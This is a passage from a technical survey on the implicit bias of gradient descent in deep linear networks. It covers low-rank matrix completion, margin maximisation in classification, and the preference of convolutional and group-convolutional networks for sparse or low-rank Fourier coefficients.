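The four corners form one component and the 5 forms another. Infinitely many rank-one completions exist, but training first fitted the corners, then the 5, and ended at rank 2. In the limit as the starting weights shrink to zero, the corner vectors end at 1 and 3 times some unit vector c, and the two middle vectors end at √5 times another unit vector c′. If θ is the angle between c and c′, the missing entries are √5 cos θ and 3√5 cos θ. The completed matrix has rank one only if cos θ is 1 or −1. Because θ depends on the random directions of the starting weights, scaling those weights down does not bring c and c′ closer together.

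Greedy low-rank learning instead fills all four gaps with zeros. It also fits the corners first, but it then reaches a saddle even among rank-one matrices, because the fitted value for the 5 could begin to grow along c without raising the rank. This violates Li and colleagues' assumption that each round ends at a local minimum for its rank.

Bai and colleagues replace this with the weaker assumption that there is no downward curvature within the set of factors to which training has so far been confined. They prove that if the current error matrix also has a unique largest singular value, a flow leaving the saddle in a random direction raises the rank by one, whether the data are connected or disconnected. The uniqueness condition fails for [2, ?; ?, 2], where both singular values grow together and training jumps from rank 0 to rank 2.

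### The theorems on nuclear norm and rank

The nuclear norm theorem applies to gradient flow on two separate d × d factors when the pattern of observed entries is disconnected and each of its components is complete. The product matrix starts at αW₀, where W₀ is a fixed full-rank matrix and α sets the scale of the product. If the endpoint of training has a limit as α → 0 and that limit fits the data, then the limit has the smallest nuclear norm among all completions.

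Bai and colleagues prove this by diagonalising each observed block. The conservation law for neighbouring factors gives a shorter argument if both factors start near zero. Let A contain the rows of W₂ that belong to one component, and B the corresponding columns of W₁. Each component is a separate system, so AᵀA − BBᵀ stays at its tiny initial value. In the limit AᵀA = BBᵀ, which gives

(AB)(AB)ᵀ = (AAᵀ)².

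The nuclear norm of the block AB is therefore ‖A‖_F². By the same reasoning, the nuclear norm of W is ‖W₂‖_F², which is the sum of ‖A‖_F² over all components and so equals the sum of the nuclear norms of the component blocks. The nuclear norm of any completion is at least the sum for its own blocks, and when every component is complete, the data fix all of these blocks.

In M₁ the block [1, 2; 3, ?] is incomplete. Training fills the gap with 6, which makes the block rank one with nuclear norm √50 ≈ 7.07. Filling it with 1 would give the block a nuclear norm of 5. The whole matrix, however, has neither the lowest possible rank nor the smallest possible nuclear norm.

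The theorem extends the result for commuting measurements, which covers only patterns where every component is a single entry. The measurements of the four entries in the top-left block of M₂ do not commute, yet the limit has the smallest nuclear norm.

The theorem on minimum rank assumes much more. It also requires a full-rank W₀ and a limit that exists and fits the data, but it adds the assumption that at each rank k it passes through, training reaches the best fit among all matrices of rank k. Training then stops at the lowest rank that can fit the data. The added assumption contains nearly all of this conclusion. Connectivity does not appear in the theorem.

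Bai and colleagues found experimentally that connected observations lead to the lowest rank, and they leave a proof to future work. They tested 23 patterns of observed entries in a 3 × 3 matrix, treating patterns as the same if they differ only by reordering or transposition. All the connected patterns gave the lowest rank, but the list omits two connected patterns with five entries, so the check was not quite exhaustive. They found the same tendency in 4 × 4 matrices of rank one to three and in a 20 × 20 matrix of rank two.

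Shin and Yun proved a result for a small connected case that does not require the initialisation to shrink to zero. The observed entries are the first column of a 2 × 2 matrix, both nonzero, and the theorem assumes that the loss reaches zero. If both entries are 1 and b₁ starts near zero, then at the end of training the component of a₁ perpendicular to b₁ accounts for at most a fraction of about 1.4‖W₂(0)‖_F² of the squared length of a₁. The same bound holds for a₂. A small initial W₂ therefore makes the rows a₁ and a₂ nearly parallel and the product nearly rank one.

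Even for connected data, the starting weights needed to reach a low-rank solution can be too small to use. For [1, 2; 3, ?], a starting variance of about 10⁻⁷ was enough for Bai and colleagues to find the rank-one value, 6. When they replaced the 3 with 20, the missing entry had to reach 40, and the second singular value fell to almost nothing only with extremely small starting weights, such as a variance of 10⁻⁸³. While the missing entry grows, the remaining error also makes a second direction grow, so that direction has to start small enough to stay negligible throughout. With 100 in place of 20, they judged the rank-one solution nearly impossible to reach at machine precision.

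### Proofs for randomly observed entries

Two papers prove recovery when the observed entries are random. RIP fails as soon as one entry is missing, so the proofs assume that the target is incoherent, meaning that its eigenvectors are spread over many rows. They must also show that no row of the factor U becomes much larger than the others during training.

Like Stöger and Zhu, they do this by comparing the real run with hypothetical ones. They use one hypothetical run for each row l, in which the data include every entry of row l and column l.

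*Rank-1 Matrix Completion with Gradient Descent and Small Random Initialization* (Kim and Chung, 2022) studies a symmetric n × n target of rank one whose nonzero eigenvalue λ is positive. The model is uuᵀ, where u is a single vector initialised at random. Because the model has rank one from the start, the theorem shows that training reaches the target, but not that it is biased toward low rank. Throughout the early stage, u stays close to the path it would take if every entry were observed. After about ln(√(λn)/β)/(ηλ) steps, where β is the typical starting length of u and η is the step size, u is near the solution, and an earlier local theorem guarantees fast convergence from there.

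*Convergence of Gradient Descent with Small Initialization for Unregularized Matrix Completion* (Ma and Fattahi, 2024) covers targets of any rank r, again symmetric and without negative eigenvalues. The model is UUᵀ, where U can have from r to n columns. U starts at α times a matrix whose largest singular value is 1. This starting matrix must overlap enough with the target's column space. Ma and Fattahi show that random Gaussian matrices meet this condition if U has at least n/2 columns. For fewer columns, they compute the starting matrix from the observed entries.

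| Theorem | Target rank | Columns of U | Observed entries | Size of the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Chung | 1 | 1 | n log²² n | length of u between n⁻¹⁰ and about n^(−1/4) |
| Ma and Fattahi, rank unknown | r | r to n | nr⁹ log⁶(1/α) log² n | α at most about n^(−1/2) |
| Ma and Fattahi, rank known | r | r | nr⁹ log⁸ n | α about 1/n |

The table omits constants and the dependence on incoherence and the condition number, and applies to targets whose eigenvalues are of order 1. Kim and Chung's upper limit on the size of the initialisation is for the minimum number of observed entries, and it rises as more entries are observed.

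With surplus columns, the final error is proportional to α, and neither this error nor the required number of observed entries depends on how many columns U has. Many matrices can fit the data in this case, so the theorem establishes a bias toward the low-rank target. But the required number of entries grows as α shrinks, so the theorem does not cover the limit α → 0 for a fixed set of entries. When U has exactly r columns, gradient descent reaches any desired accuracy from an initialisation of fixed size.

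These sample sizes are useful only for their scaling with n. If the omitted constant were 1, n log²² n would exceed the matrix's n² entries until n reached about 10⁴⁴, although Kim and Chung say that a more careful proof would remove about half of the logarithmic factors. For r = 10, nr⁹ alone exceeds n² until n reaches a billion. A pattern of slightly more than n ln n random entries is almost certainly connected, so the theorems agree with the experiments of Bai and colleagues, but they do not cover sparse connected patterns such as M₃.

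### Menon's question and the effect of a third layer

The simplest disconnected problem is a 2 × 2 matrix with only its diagonal observed:

[1, ?; ?, 1].

Its rank-one completions are [1, a; 1/a, 1] for any nonzero a. Menon (2024), in *The Geometry of the Deep Linear Network*, reports that in numerical experiments, runs from random starts tend toward these low-rank solutions and cluster around the all-ones matrix. He asks for a proof that, at any depth and from suitable balanced starts, the product matrix converges to a rank-one solution. He also asks whether some starts with nonzero loss lead to other solutions.

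If every factor starts at α times the identity, it stays a multiple of the identity throughout training. The product therefore converges, at any depth, to the identity matrix, which has rank 2.

For other starts, three layers behave differently from two because the observed entries influence each other. An error on one entry changes another at a rate proportional to the inner product of their gradients with respect to all the weights. With two layers, this inner product is zero for entries that share no row or column. For w₁₁ and w₂₂ in a three-layer product W₃W₂W₁, it equals

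(row 1 of W₃ · row 2 of W₃) × (column 1 of W₁ · column 2 of W₁).

The middle matrix W₂ causes the coupling, because its weights contribute to both entries. Shin and Yun call the dynamics decoupled if the observed entries can be divided into groups whose gradients remain perpendicular throughout training, and coupled otherwise. They prove that with three or more layers and independent random initial weights from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, the dynamics are coupled with probability one for every pattern of observations. Starting from the identity is an exception, because both inner products in the formula are zero.

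### The theorem for observed blocks

Coupling alone does not determine the rank of the solution. Shin and Yun calculate this rank for a d × d matrix whose observed entries form n blocks of size s × s along the diagonal, so d = ns. All observed entries equal w* > 0. Every factor starts with α on its diagonal and α/m elsewhere, where m > 1. As m grows, this initialisation approaches α times the identity.

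They prove that gradient flow reaches zero loss and that the final matrix has at most n nonzero singular values, one large value σ₁ and n − 1 equal smaller values σ₂. In all cases,

σ₁ + (n − 1)σ₂ = dw*.

With two layers, the ratio of the two values is

σ₁/σ₂ = ((m + d − 1)/(m − 1))²,

which does not depend on α. With L ≥ 3 layers and finite m, they satisfy

σ₂^(−(L−2)/L) − σ₁^(−(L−2)/L) = (m/α)^(L−2) · [(m − 1)^(−(L−2)) − (m + d − 1)^(−(L−2))].

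As α shrinks, the right side grows without bound, so σ₂ tends to zero. With the exact identity initialisation, all n singular values equal sw* at every depth of two or more.

Menon's problem has d = n = 2, s = 1 and w* = 1. With m = 3, each factor starts with eigenvalue 4α/3 along (1, 1) and 2α/3 along (1, −1). By symmetry the product keeps the form [x, y; y, x], so its singular vectors stay fixed. The gradient is (x − 1) times the identity, so it acts equally on both directions. The difference between the final singular values therefore comes entirely from the larger initial eigenvalue along (1, 1).

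With two layers, the singular values keep their initial ratio of (4/3)² : (2/3)² = 4 : 1. They must add up to 2, so they end at 1.6 and 0.4 whatever α is, and the completed matrix is [1, 0.6; 0.6, 1].

With three layers, each singular value follows σ̇ = 3σ^(4/3)(1 − x), so σ^(−1/3) falls at the same rate 1 − x in both directions. The difference between the two inverse cube roots stays constant:

σ₂^(−1/3) − σ₁^(−1/3) = 3/(2α) − 3/(4α) = 3/(4α).

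For α = 0.1 the right side is 7.5. Since σ₁ is close to 2, σ₂^(−1/3) is about 8.29 and σ₂ is about 0.0018. For α = 0.01, σ₂ is about 0.000002. As α shrinks, the missing entries approach 1, so the product approaches the all-ones matrix that Menon describes.

Since α measures one factor here, the next table compares the smaller singular value at equal values of α^L.

| α^L | Two layers | Three layers | Four layers |
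|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.4 | 0.0018 | 0.00034 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.4 | 0.0000023 | 0.00000035 |

A start close to the identity needs a smaller α, because the direction (1, 1) starts with a smaller advantage. With m = 100 and three layers, α = 0.1 gives singular values of about 1.29 and 0.71. The smaller one drops to about 0.0001 only at α = 0.001.

Shin and Yun describe the result as resolving Menon's question "for a family of initializations". Since Menon asked about suitable initial conditions, one family is enough to show that convergence toward rank one can happen. However, for any fixed α > 0, the second singular value stays positive and the final matrix has rank 2. It becomes rank one only in the limit α → 0. These initializations also fix the singular vectors in advance. The theorem does not cover random initial weights, for which the singular vectors usually rotate during training.

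Experiments suggest the pattern is more general. Shin and Yun ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts on a 3 × 3 matrix with ones on its diagonal. Two-layer factorisations tended toward high rank, while deeper ones reached lower effective ranks. Deeper factorisations also reached lower ranks on a 5 × 5 matrix with diagonal entries 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and with other optimisers, including Adam.

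Every matrix [1, y; y, 1] with y between −1 and 1 has nuclear norm 2, the smallest possible value, so low rank and low nuclear norm do not conflict in this problem. The two-layer, three-layer and identity-start solutions all have this norm, so the theorem is consistent with the one for commuting measurements. Depth affects which minimum-nuclear-norm solution training reaches.

### Training on more entries later

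The entries available early in training can also affect what a model learns after more are added. Loss of plasticity is the tendency of a trained model to adapt less well to new data than a freshly initialised one. To test for it, Shin and Yun took the models of depth two to five they had trained on 2,000 entries of a rank-5 target and continued training them with 1,000 more entries added. For comparison, they trained new models on all 3,000 entries from the start.

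The pre-trained two-layer models kept a higher effective rank and a larger reconstruction error than the new ones. Deeper models had already reached a low rank on the first 2,000 entries and were affected much less. Kleinman and colleagues had reported that loss of plasticity gets worse with depth. Shin and Yun point out that Kleinman's experiments ran for a fixed number of steps, while their own runs continued until the loss fell below a threshold.

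Their theory covers two layers. In the 2 × 2 case, they first train on two equal diagonal entries w* from the identity initialisation, which brings both factors to √w* times the identity. They then reveal w₁₂* > 0 from a rank-one target, so the correct value of the last entry, w₂₁, is w*²/w₁₂*, which is positive. They prove that the loss falls at least as fast as e^(−2w*t) after this, and that w₂₁ is negative at every later time.

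Raising w₁₂ to fit the new entry also pushes the two diagonal entries above their targets, and correcting this overshoot drives w₂₁ below zero. With w* = 1 and w₁₂* = 0.1, the correct value of w₂₁ is 10, so training moves it in the wrong direction.

They also bound the stable rank, ‖W‖_F² divided by the square of the largest singular value, which is 1 for a rank-one matrix and at most 2 here. The final matrix has a stable rank of at least

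1 + exp(−8w₁₂*/w*).

This is about 1.45 for w₁₂* = 0.1 but only 1.0003 for w₁₂* = 1, so the bound guarantees a clearly higher rank only when the new entry is small compared with the old ones.

For larger matrices, they prove that if the pre-trained model already fits the enlarged data closely enough, it moves to a nearby solution and its stable rank barely changes. In one example with a rank-one target, the model first trains on the diagonal entries, then also trains on all the entries above the diagonal, which are much smaller. For a 100 × 100 matrix, each factor keeps a stable rank of at least about 95.

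The evidence that deeper models have an advantage in this setting is experimental. The advantage also depends on initialisation, because pre-training on the diagonal from an exact identity initialisation gives a full-rank matrix at any depth.

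## Linear networks trained to classify: margins, layer norms and sparse frequencies

In the completion problems so far, training approaches zero loss at finite weights in most cases, and the endpoint depends on the initial weights. In classification with an exponential loss, the weights instead grow without bound if the linear network can separate the two classes of training examples. The theorems for this setting describe the direction in which the weights grow, and they hold for any scale of the initial weights.

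### Growing weights and the margin

Let each example be a vector x_i with a label y_i of +1 or −1. A linear network with one output computes ⟨β, x⟩, where the vector β is the product of all its layers, and predicts the sign of this number. The exponential loss is

Σ_i exp(−y_i⟨β, x_i⟩).

If some β classifies every example correctly, doubling β makes every term of the loss smaller, so no finite β minimises the loss. The loss approaches zero only as β grows without bound. The length of β does not affect the predicted classes, so the question is which direction β/‖β‖ approaches. The logistic loss, which is common in practice, has the same exponential tail and leads to the same results.

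The margin of β is the smallest value of y_i⟨β, x_i⟩/‖β‖. If β classifies every example correctly, this is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. The direction with the largest margin solves

minimise ‖β‖² subject to y_i⟨β, x_i⟩ ≥ 1 for every i.

Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent directly on β converges to this direction. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, extended the analysis to several layers. Write θ for all the weights together and f_i(θ) for the output on example i. The direction of θ is then a stationary point of

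minimise ‖θ‖² subject to y_i f_i(θ) ≥ 1 for every i,

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared Frobenius norms of the layers.

The equation for gradient flow explains why:

θ̇ = Σ_i exp(−y_i f_i) y_i ∇f_i.

If two examples have correct outputs of size 10 and 12, the exponential factor for the second is 14 per cent of that for the first. Once the outputs have doubled to 20 and 24, it is only 2 per cent. Eventually only the examples with the smallest outputs, the support vectors, affect training. If θ settles into a direction, θ̇ must eventually point the same way, so θ lines up with a nonnegative combination of the vectors y_i∇f_i for the support vectors. These requirements on θ are the first-order (KKT) conditions of the problem above.

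The argument requires the network to be homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^L. Linear networks without bias terms have this property. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved the result for a wide class of such networks, provided that the loss at some point falls low enough to guarantee that the training data are classified correctly. Their proof left open whether the direction of the weights could keep moving among several stationary points. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved that the direction converges for networks built from common kinds of layer, including linear and convolutional ones.

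### From small weights to small singular values

The constraints depend only on the product matrix W, so the problem favours matrices that small factors can produce. Over all factorisations W = W_L ··· W₁, the smallest total squared norm is

min Σ_l ‖W_l‖_F² = L Σ_r σ_r^(2/L),

where the σ_r are the singular values of W. Dai, Karzand and Srebro (2021), in *Representation Costs of Linear Neural Networks*, state this for inner dimensions at least as large as the smaller side of W.

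The identity follows from balance. Take a factorisation with the smallest total and a small symmetric matrix S. Replacing W_l by (I + S)W_l and W_{l+1} by W_{l+1}(I + S)⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged. To first order, the total squared norm changes by

2⟨S, W_l W_lᵀ − W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1}⟩.

This change is zero for every S at a minimum, so W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1} = W_l W_lᵀ. The smallest factors are therefore balanced, and each of the L factors has singular values σ_r^(1/L) and contributes Σ σ_r^(2/L) to the total.

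For W = diag(4, 1) and L = 2, the formula gives 2(4 + 1) = 10. Setting both factors to diag(2, 1) reaches this value, since each has squared norm 5. Using diag(4, 1) and the identity as the factors instead gives a total of 17 + 2 = 19.

With two layers, the cost is always twice the nuclear norm. With more layers, it is L times a power of the Schatten-2/L quasi-norm, which distinguishes between matrices of equal nuclear norm:

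| Product matrix | Two layers | Three layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| diag(2.5, 2.5) | 10 | 11.05 | 12.65 |
| diag(4, 1) | 10 | 10.56 | 12 |
| diag(5, 0) | 10 | 8.77 | 8.94 |

*Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) notes that the cost is not convex for L > 2, so a stationary point need not be the best solution. In *Implicit Bias of SGD in L2-Regularized Linear DNNs*, Wang and Jacot (2024) study the same cost when it comes from weight decay, an explicit penalty on the squared weights, and find local minima of several ranks for L > 2.

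### One output: rank-one layers and the ordinary margin

If the network is fully connected and has one output, W is a single row, β. Its only non-zero singular value is its length ‖β‖, so the smallest total squared norm of the layer weights is L‖β‖^(2/L). For any number of layers L, this increases with ‖β‖, so keeping the weights small is equivalent to keeping β short, and the predictor is the ordinary maximum-margin one.

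Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, proved that gradient flow reaches this predictor. They assume that the initial gradient is nonzero and that the initial loss is no higher than the zero predictor's. The loss then goes to zero, every layer grows without bound, and each W_l/‖W_l‖_F approaches a rank-one matrix whose output direction matches the input direction of the next layer. To identify the limit of β, they also assume that the support vectors span the input space, and they exclude a negligible set of data sets. Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020), in *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks*, give a different proof of the maximum-margin result, which requires only that the total exponential loss falls below 1 at some time.

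The layers approach rank one because of the conservation law. The last layer is a single row, so W_LᵀW_L has rank one. Since W_LᵀW_L − W_{L−1}W_{L−1}ᵀ never changes, W_{L−1}W_{L−1}ᵀ is always a rank-one matrix plus a fixed matrix, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier layer in turn. In each layer, the squares of all singular values except the largest add up to at most a constant D, which depends only on the initialisation and is zero if the initialisation is balanced. The largest singular value grows without limit, so the others become negligible by comparison.

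This happens slowly. By Lyu and Li's estimate, the norm of the weights grows like (ln t)^(1/L), so the bound on the other singular values' share of a layer's squared norm falls like (ln t)^(−2/L). With four layers, ln t must quadruple to halve the bound.

The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes this result as a bias towards minimising the rank of the weight matrices. But the low rank of the layers doesn't make the predictor any simpler, because their product has rank one from the start and converges to the same direction as the weight vector of a one-layer network.

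With several outputs, W is a matrix and its rank can vary. Gunasekar and colleagues argue in their 2018 paper that training a two-layer network favours a large margin relative to the nuclear norm of W, whereas training W directly favours a large margin relative to its Frobenius norm. They suspected, but did not prove, that more layers would favour low rank more strongly.

### Convolutional layers and sparse frequencies

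Convolutional layers change the bias even when there is only one output. Gunasekar and colleagues studied networks with L − 1 convolutional layers followed by a fully connected one. Each convolutional layer arranges its d inputs in a circle and applies the same filter at every position:

(h ⋆ w)[i] = (1/√d) Σ_k w[k] h[i + k],

where positions past the end wrap round to the beginning. The filter has full width, which means that it has d weights of its own. These networks can represent every linear predictor, just like fully connected ones.

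The discrete Fourier transform writes a vector as a sum of waves of different frequencies. It turns convolution into multiplication, so each Fourier coefficient β̂_k of the predictor is the product of L coefficients, one from each layer. The transform also preserves squared length. The cheapest way to produce β̂_k is therefore to give every layer a coefficient of size |β̂_k|^(1/L), and the smallest total squared norm is

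L Σ_k |β̂_k|^(2/L).

The magnitudes of the Fourier coefficients replace the singular values. With two layers, the cost is twice the sum of these magnitudes, which favours predictors with few frequencies. More layers favour sparsity more strongly.

Yun and colleagues give an example with the input (1, 2) labelled +1 and the input (0, −3) labelled −1. Because β has two entries, it has only two frequencies, with coefficients (β₁ + β₂)/√2 and (β₁ − β₂)/√2. The table gives the predictor that training favours for each two-layer network, scaled so that the smallest output is 1. In a diagonal network, every layer multiplies each entry of the input by its own weight, so the smallest sum of squared weights that produces β is twice the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

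| Two-layer network | Predictor β | Fourier coefficients | Length | Sum of absolute entries | Sum of Fourier magnitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.42, −0.14 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Diagonal | (0, 0.5) | 0.35, −0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Convolutional | (0.33, 0.33) | 0.47, 0 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.47 |

The convolutional network favours a single-frequency predictor, even though both of the predictor's entries are non-zero. *Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Networks* (Lawrence, Georgiev and colleagues, 2022) extended the result to convolutions over any finite group, including non-commutative groups.

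### Convergence assumptions and the choice of stationary point

The convolutional theorem of Gunasekar and colleagues assumes that

- the loss goes to zero;
- the weights converge in direction to a network that classifies every example correctly;
- the gradient with respect to β converges in direction;
- the phases of the Fourier coefficients converge.

For two layers, they then prove that β converges to the direction with the smallest sum of Fourier magnitudes. For more layers, they prove convergence only to a stationary point of the 2/L quasi-norm problem.

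Yun and colleagues replace some of these assumptions with a condition on the initialisation. At every frequency, the last layer must start with a smaller coefficient than each of the other layers, by at least a fixed amount. Setting the last layer to zero and drawing the others at random satisfies this with probability one. They prove that the loss then goes to zero, but still need to assume that the gradient with respect to β converges in direction. In the ICLR version of their paper, they wrongly claimed that this assumption was unnecessary, and they later corrected the error.

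Keeping only the input (1, 2), with label +1, shows how the stationary points can differ. The input's Fourier coefficients are 2.12 and −0.71. The predictor (−1, 1) also gives an output of 1, and it uses only the second frequency, with coefficient −1.41. Its quasi-norm is 1.41, three times that of (0.33, 0.33). It is still a stationary point for three or more layers, because |z|^(2/L) rises infinitely steeply at zero. Adding a little of the first frequency would therefore increase the quasi-norm by more than the smaller second coefficient would reduce it.

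Gradient flow can reach this worse solution. Suppose a three-layer network starts balanced and the coefficients of β start with the same signs as those of the input. If s_k is the magnitude of coefficient k, then s_k^(−1/3) falls at a rate proportional to the input's coefficient at that frequency, which is three times as large for the first frequency as for the second. The coefficient whose s_k^(−1/3) reaches zero first grows without bound, while the other stays finite. The second frequency therefore dominates if its coefficient starts more than 3³ = 27 times as large as the first. Scaling the whole initialisation does not affect the outcome, but changing the ratio of the starting coefficients can. With two layers, the first frequency dominates from every such start.

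For two layers, (−1, 1) is a stationary point of the problem for the weights if every weight for the first frequency is zero, because such weights receive no gradient. It is not a stationary point of the problem for β. Gunasekar and colleagues note that the two problems have the same best solutions but not always the same stationary points, so they prove their convolutional theorems directly for β.

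The starting scale also matters in practice, because real training stops at a positive loss. In the two-layer version of the example, suppose both coefficients of β start with magnitude α², where α is the magnitude of one factor. When the loss has fallen to 10⁻⁵, the second coefficient is 0.07 per cent of the first for α = 0.01, but 35 per cent for α = 1. With α = 1, the loss would have to fall to about 10⁻⁹²⁴ before the second coefficient was 1 per cent of the first. Yun and colleagues saw the same effect with both inputs. After two million steps the loss was about 10⁻⁵ or less, but the predictors still depended considerably on the initialisation.

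### Narrow filters

Practical convolutional networks use filters much narrower than the input. Yun and colleagues derive the limit direction for two-layer networks trained on a single example. For the input (1, 2, 3, 4) with label +1, a filter of width one gives the direction (1, 2, 3, 4), the same as a fully connected network. A filter of width two gives (2, 2, 3, 3), the direction of twice the input plus copies shifted one place left and right. A full-width filter gives (1, 1, 1, 1), a single frequency. If neighbouring entries of the input tend to have opposite signs, the width-two network subtracts the shifted copies, which strengthens high frequencies instead of low ones.

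Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar (2021), in *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm*, calculated the smallest total squared norm for two layers and any filter width K. For K = 1 it is 2√d‖β‖, and for K = d it is 2 Σ|β̂_k|. For K = 2 it is the square root of

4d · inf_{−1<a<1} Σ_k |β̂_k|²/(1 + a cos(2πk/d)),

which is unlikely to have a simple closed form. For every width, the cost is a norm that a computer can find efficiently, and it lies between 2 Σ|β̂_k| and √⌈d/K⌉ times that amount. With 28 inputs and filters of width 3, it is therefore at most 3.2 times the full-width cost.

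Convolutional layers usually apply several filters in parallel. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that, for inputs with a single channel, such as greyscale images, the number of filters does not affect the cost. With several input channels, such as the three colours of an image, β becomes a matrix with a row for each position and a column for each channel. If there are enough filters of width one, the cost is 2√d times the nuclear norm of this matrix, so the network favours low rank even with only one output.

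These theorems describe the smallest weights that produce a given predictor, so they apply to gradient descent only if training finds such weights. Experiments suggest that training often comes close. Jagadeesan and colleagues trained linear networks to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found almost the same weight norms and predictors with one, two, four and eight filters. On colour images, the norm varied when there were fewer than three filters but hardly changed beyond that.

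### Why regression from small weights differs

With squared loss, the weights usually converge to finite values, and nothing then pushes them towards the smallest factors. Training therefore does not, in general, minimise the 2/L quasi-norm. For commuting measurements, training from vanishingly small weights favours solutions with low nuclear norm at every depth.

A three-layer diagonal network shows where the two problems diverge. From a balanced start, the magnitude s_k of entry k of β satisfies

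s_k(0)^(−1/3) − s_k(t)^(−1/3) = total push on entry k up to time t,

where the push is the downhill slope of the loss in the direction that increases s_k. In regression from equal, tiny starting values, the starting term dominates, so all entries that stay non-zero need almost the same total push. As in the proof for commuting measurements, this is the optimality condition for the sum of absolute values.

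In classification, the entries s_k that determine the direction go to infinity, so s_k(t)^(−1/3) equals the push remaining after time t. This remaining push is a combination of the training examples with nonnegative coefficients. Since s_k^(−1/3) is also proportional to the derivative of s_k^(2/3), the entries satisfy the optimality condition for the 2/3 quasi-norm.

Yun and colleagues prove a general version of the regression result for diagonal networks whose last layer starts at zero. As the starting scale shrinks, the solution minimises a weighted sum of absolute values at every depth, and the weights in this sum are equal if all entries start equal. As the scale grows, the solution minimises a weighted sum of squares. For fully connected networks with one output, they prove that regression from vanishingly small weights ends at the shortest β that fits the data, at any depth, if the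 loss goes to zero. Classification with these networks also leads to a short β.

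## Linear group convolutional networks: low-rank Fourier coefficients

Circular convolution is based on the shifts of a circle. Lawrence and colleagues replaced these shifts with the elements of any finite group. When the group is non-commutative, the predictor's Fourier coefficients are matrices, and the bias toward few frequencies becomes a bias toward low-rank coefficient matrices.

### The six symmetries of a triangle

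A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo. An equilateral triangle has six symmetries: doing nothing (e), rotating by 120 or 240 degrees (r and r²), and three reflections (a, ar and ar²), where ar means "rotate, then reflect". The order matters because ar and ra are different reflections, whereas in a commutative group, such as the circular shifts, it never does.

A function on the group assigns a number to each element, so a function on the triangle group is a list of six numbers. Group convolution combines two functions g and h into a third:

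(g ⋆ h)(u) = Σ_v g(uv)h(v).

For circular shifts, uv is the sum of two positions, and the formula reduces to ordinary circular convolution up to a constant. If a group element moves the input g, the output moves in the same way, which is called equivariance.

A representation of dimension d assigns a d × d matrix ρ(u) to each element u, so that ρ(uv) = ρ(u)ρ(v). It is irreducible if no change of basis splits all its matrices into the same smaller blocks. The triangle group has three irreducible representations. The trivial one assigns 1 to every element. The sign representation assigns 1 to the rotations and −1 to the reflections. The third has dimension 2 and consists of the ordinary rotation and reflection matrices, with

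ρ(r) = [−0.5, −0.87; 0.87, −0.5] and ρ(a) = [1, 0; 0, −1].

The squares of the dimensions always add up to the size of the group, here 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. For a commutative group, every irreducible representation has dimension 1.

The Fourier coefficient of a function f at ρ is the matrix

f̂(ρ) = Σ_u f(u)ρ(u).

The transform therefore turns six numbers into two numbers and a 2 × 2 matrix. It also turns convolution into matrix multiplication, because the coefficient of g ⋆ h is ĝ(ρ)ĥ(ρ)†, where † is the conjugate transpose. Substituting w = uv gives ρ(u) = ρ(w)ρ(v)†, which separates the double sum into these two factors.

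### The network and the cost of a predictor

The input x to Lawrence and colleagues' network is a function on the group. It passes through L − 1 group convolutions, each with a single filter that has one weight per group element. A fully connected last layer then produces one number:

⟨x ⋆ w₁ ⋆ ··· ⋆ w_{L−1}, w_L⟩ = ⟨x, β⟩, with β̂(ρ) = ŵ_L(ρ) ··· ŵ₁(ρ).

At each representation, the network is therefore a small matrix factorisation of depth L. Training minimises the exponential loss on two linearly separable classes.

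The identity for the smallest factors of a matrix now applies to each coefficient. With |G| for the number of group elements, d_ρ for the dimension of ρ and σ_r for the singular values of β̂(ρ), the smallest total squared weight that produces β is

(L/|G|) Σ_ρ d_ρ Σ_r σ_r^(2/L).

Up to a constant and an outer power, this is the Schatten-2/L quasi-norm of a large matrix that contains each block β̂(ρ) d_ρ times.

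For example, take one training input on the triangle group, with label +1 and values (2, −1, −1, 1, 0, 0) on (e, r, r², a, ar, ar²). Its Fourier coefficients are 1, −1 and the matrix diag(4, 2). The table compares three predictors that all output exactly 1 on this input. The last column is the sum Σ_ρ d_ρ Σ_r σ_r, which is the two-layer cost up to a constant.

| Predictor | Values of β | One-dimensional coefficients | 2 × 2 coefficient | Length | Weighted sum of singular values |
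|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | (0.29, −0.14, −0.14, 0.14, 0, 0) | 0.14, −0.14 | diag(0.57, 0.29) | 0.38 | 2.0 |
| Smallest weighted sum | (0.25, −0.125, −0.125, 0.25, −0.125, −0.125) | 0, 0 | diag(0.75, 0) | 0.43 | 1.5 |
| A worse alternative | (0.5, −0.25, −0.25, −0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | 0, 0 | diag(0, 1.5) | 0.87 | 3.0 |

A fully connected network favours the predictor with the smallest Euclidean norm, which uses every available singular direction of the input. A two-layer group convolutional network instead favours a predictor that uses only the direction with the largest singular value, so its 2 × 2 Fourier coefficient has rank one.

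The factor d_ρ matters more as depth grows. A rank-one coefficient of a two-dimensional representation counts twice, and a one-dimensional coefficient counts once. In this example, the rank-one matrix has the smallest penalty for up to five layers. The constant predictor, with β = 1 everywhere, has the same penalty at six layers and a smaller one with more layers.

### The two theorems

For a commutative group, every coefficient is a single number, and the network fits the general framework of Yun and colleagues. Lawrence and colleagues conclude that β converges in direction to a stationary point of

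minimise (Σ_ρ |β̂(ρ)|^(2/L))^(L/2) subject to y_i⟨x_i, β⟩ ≥ 1 for every i.

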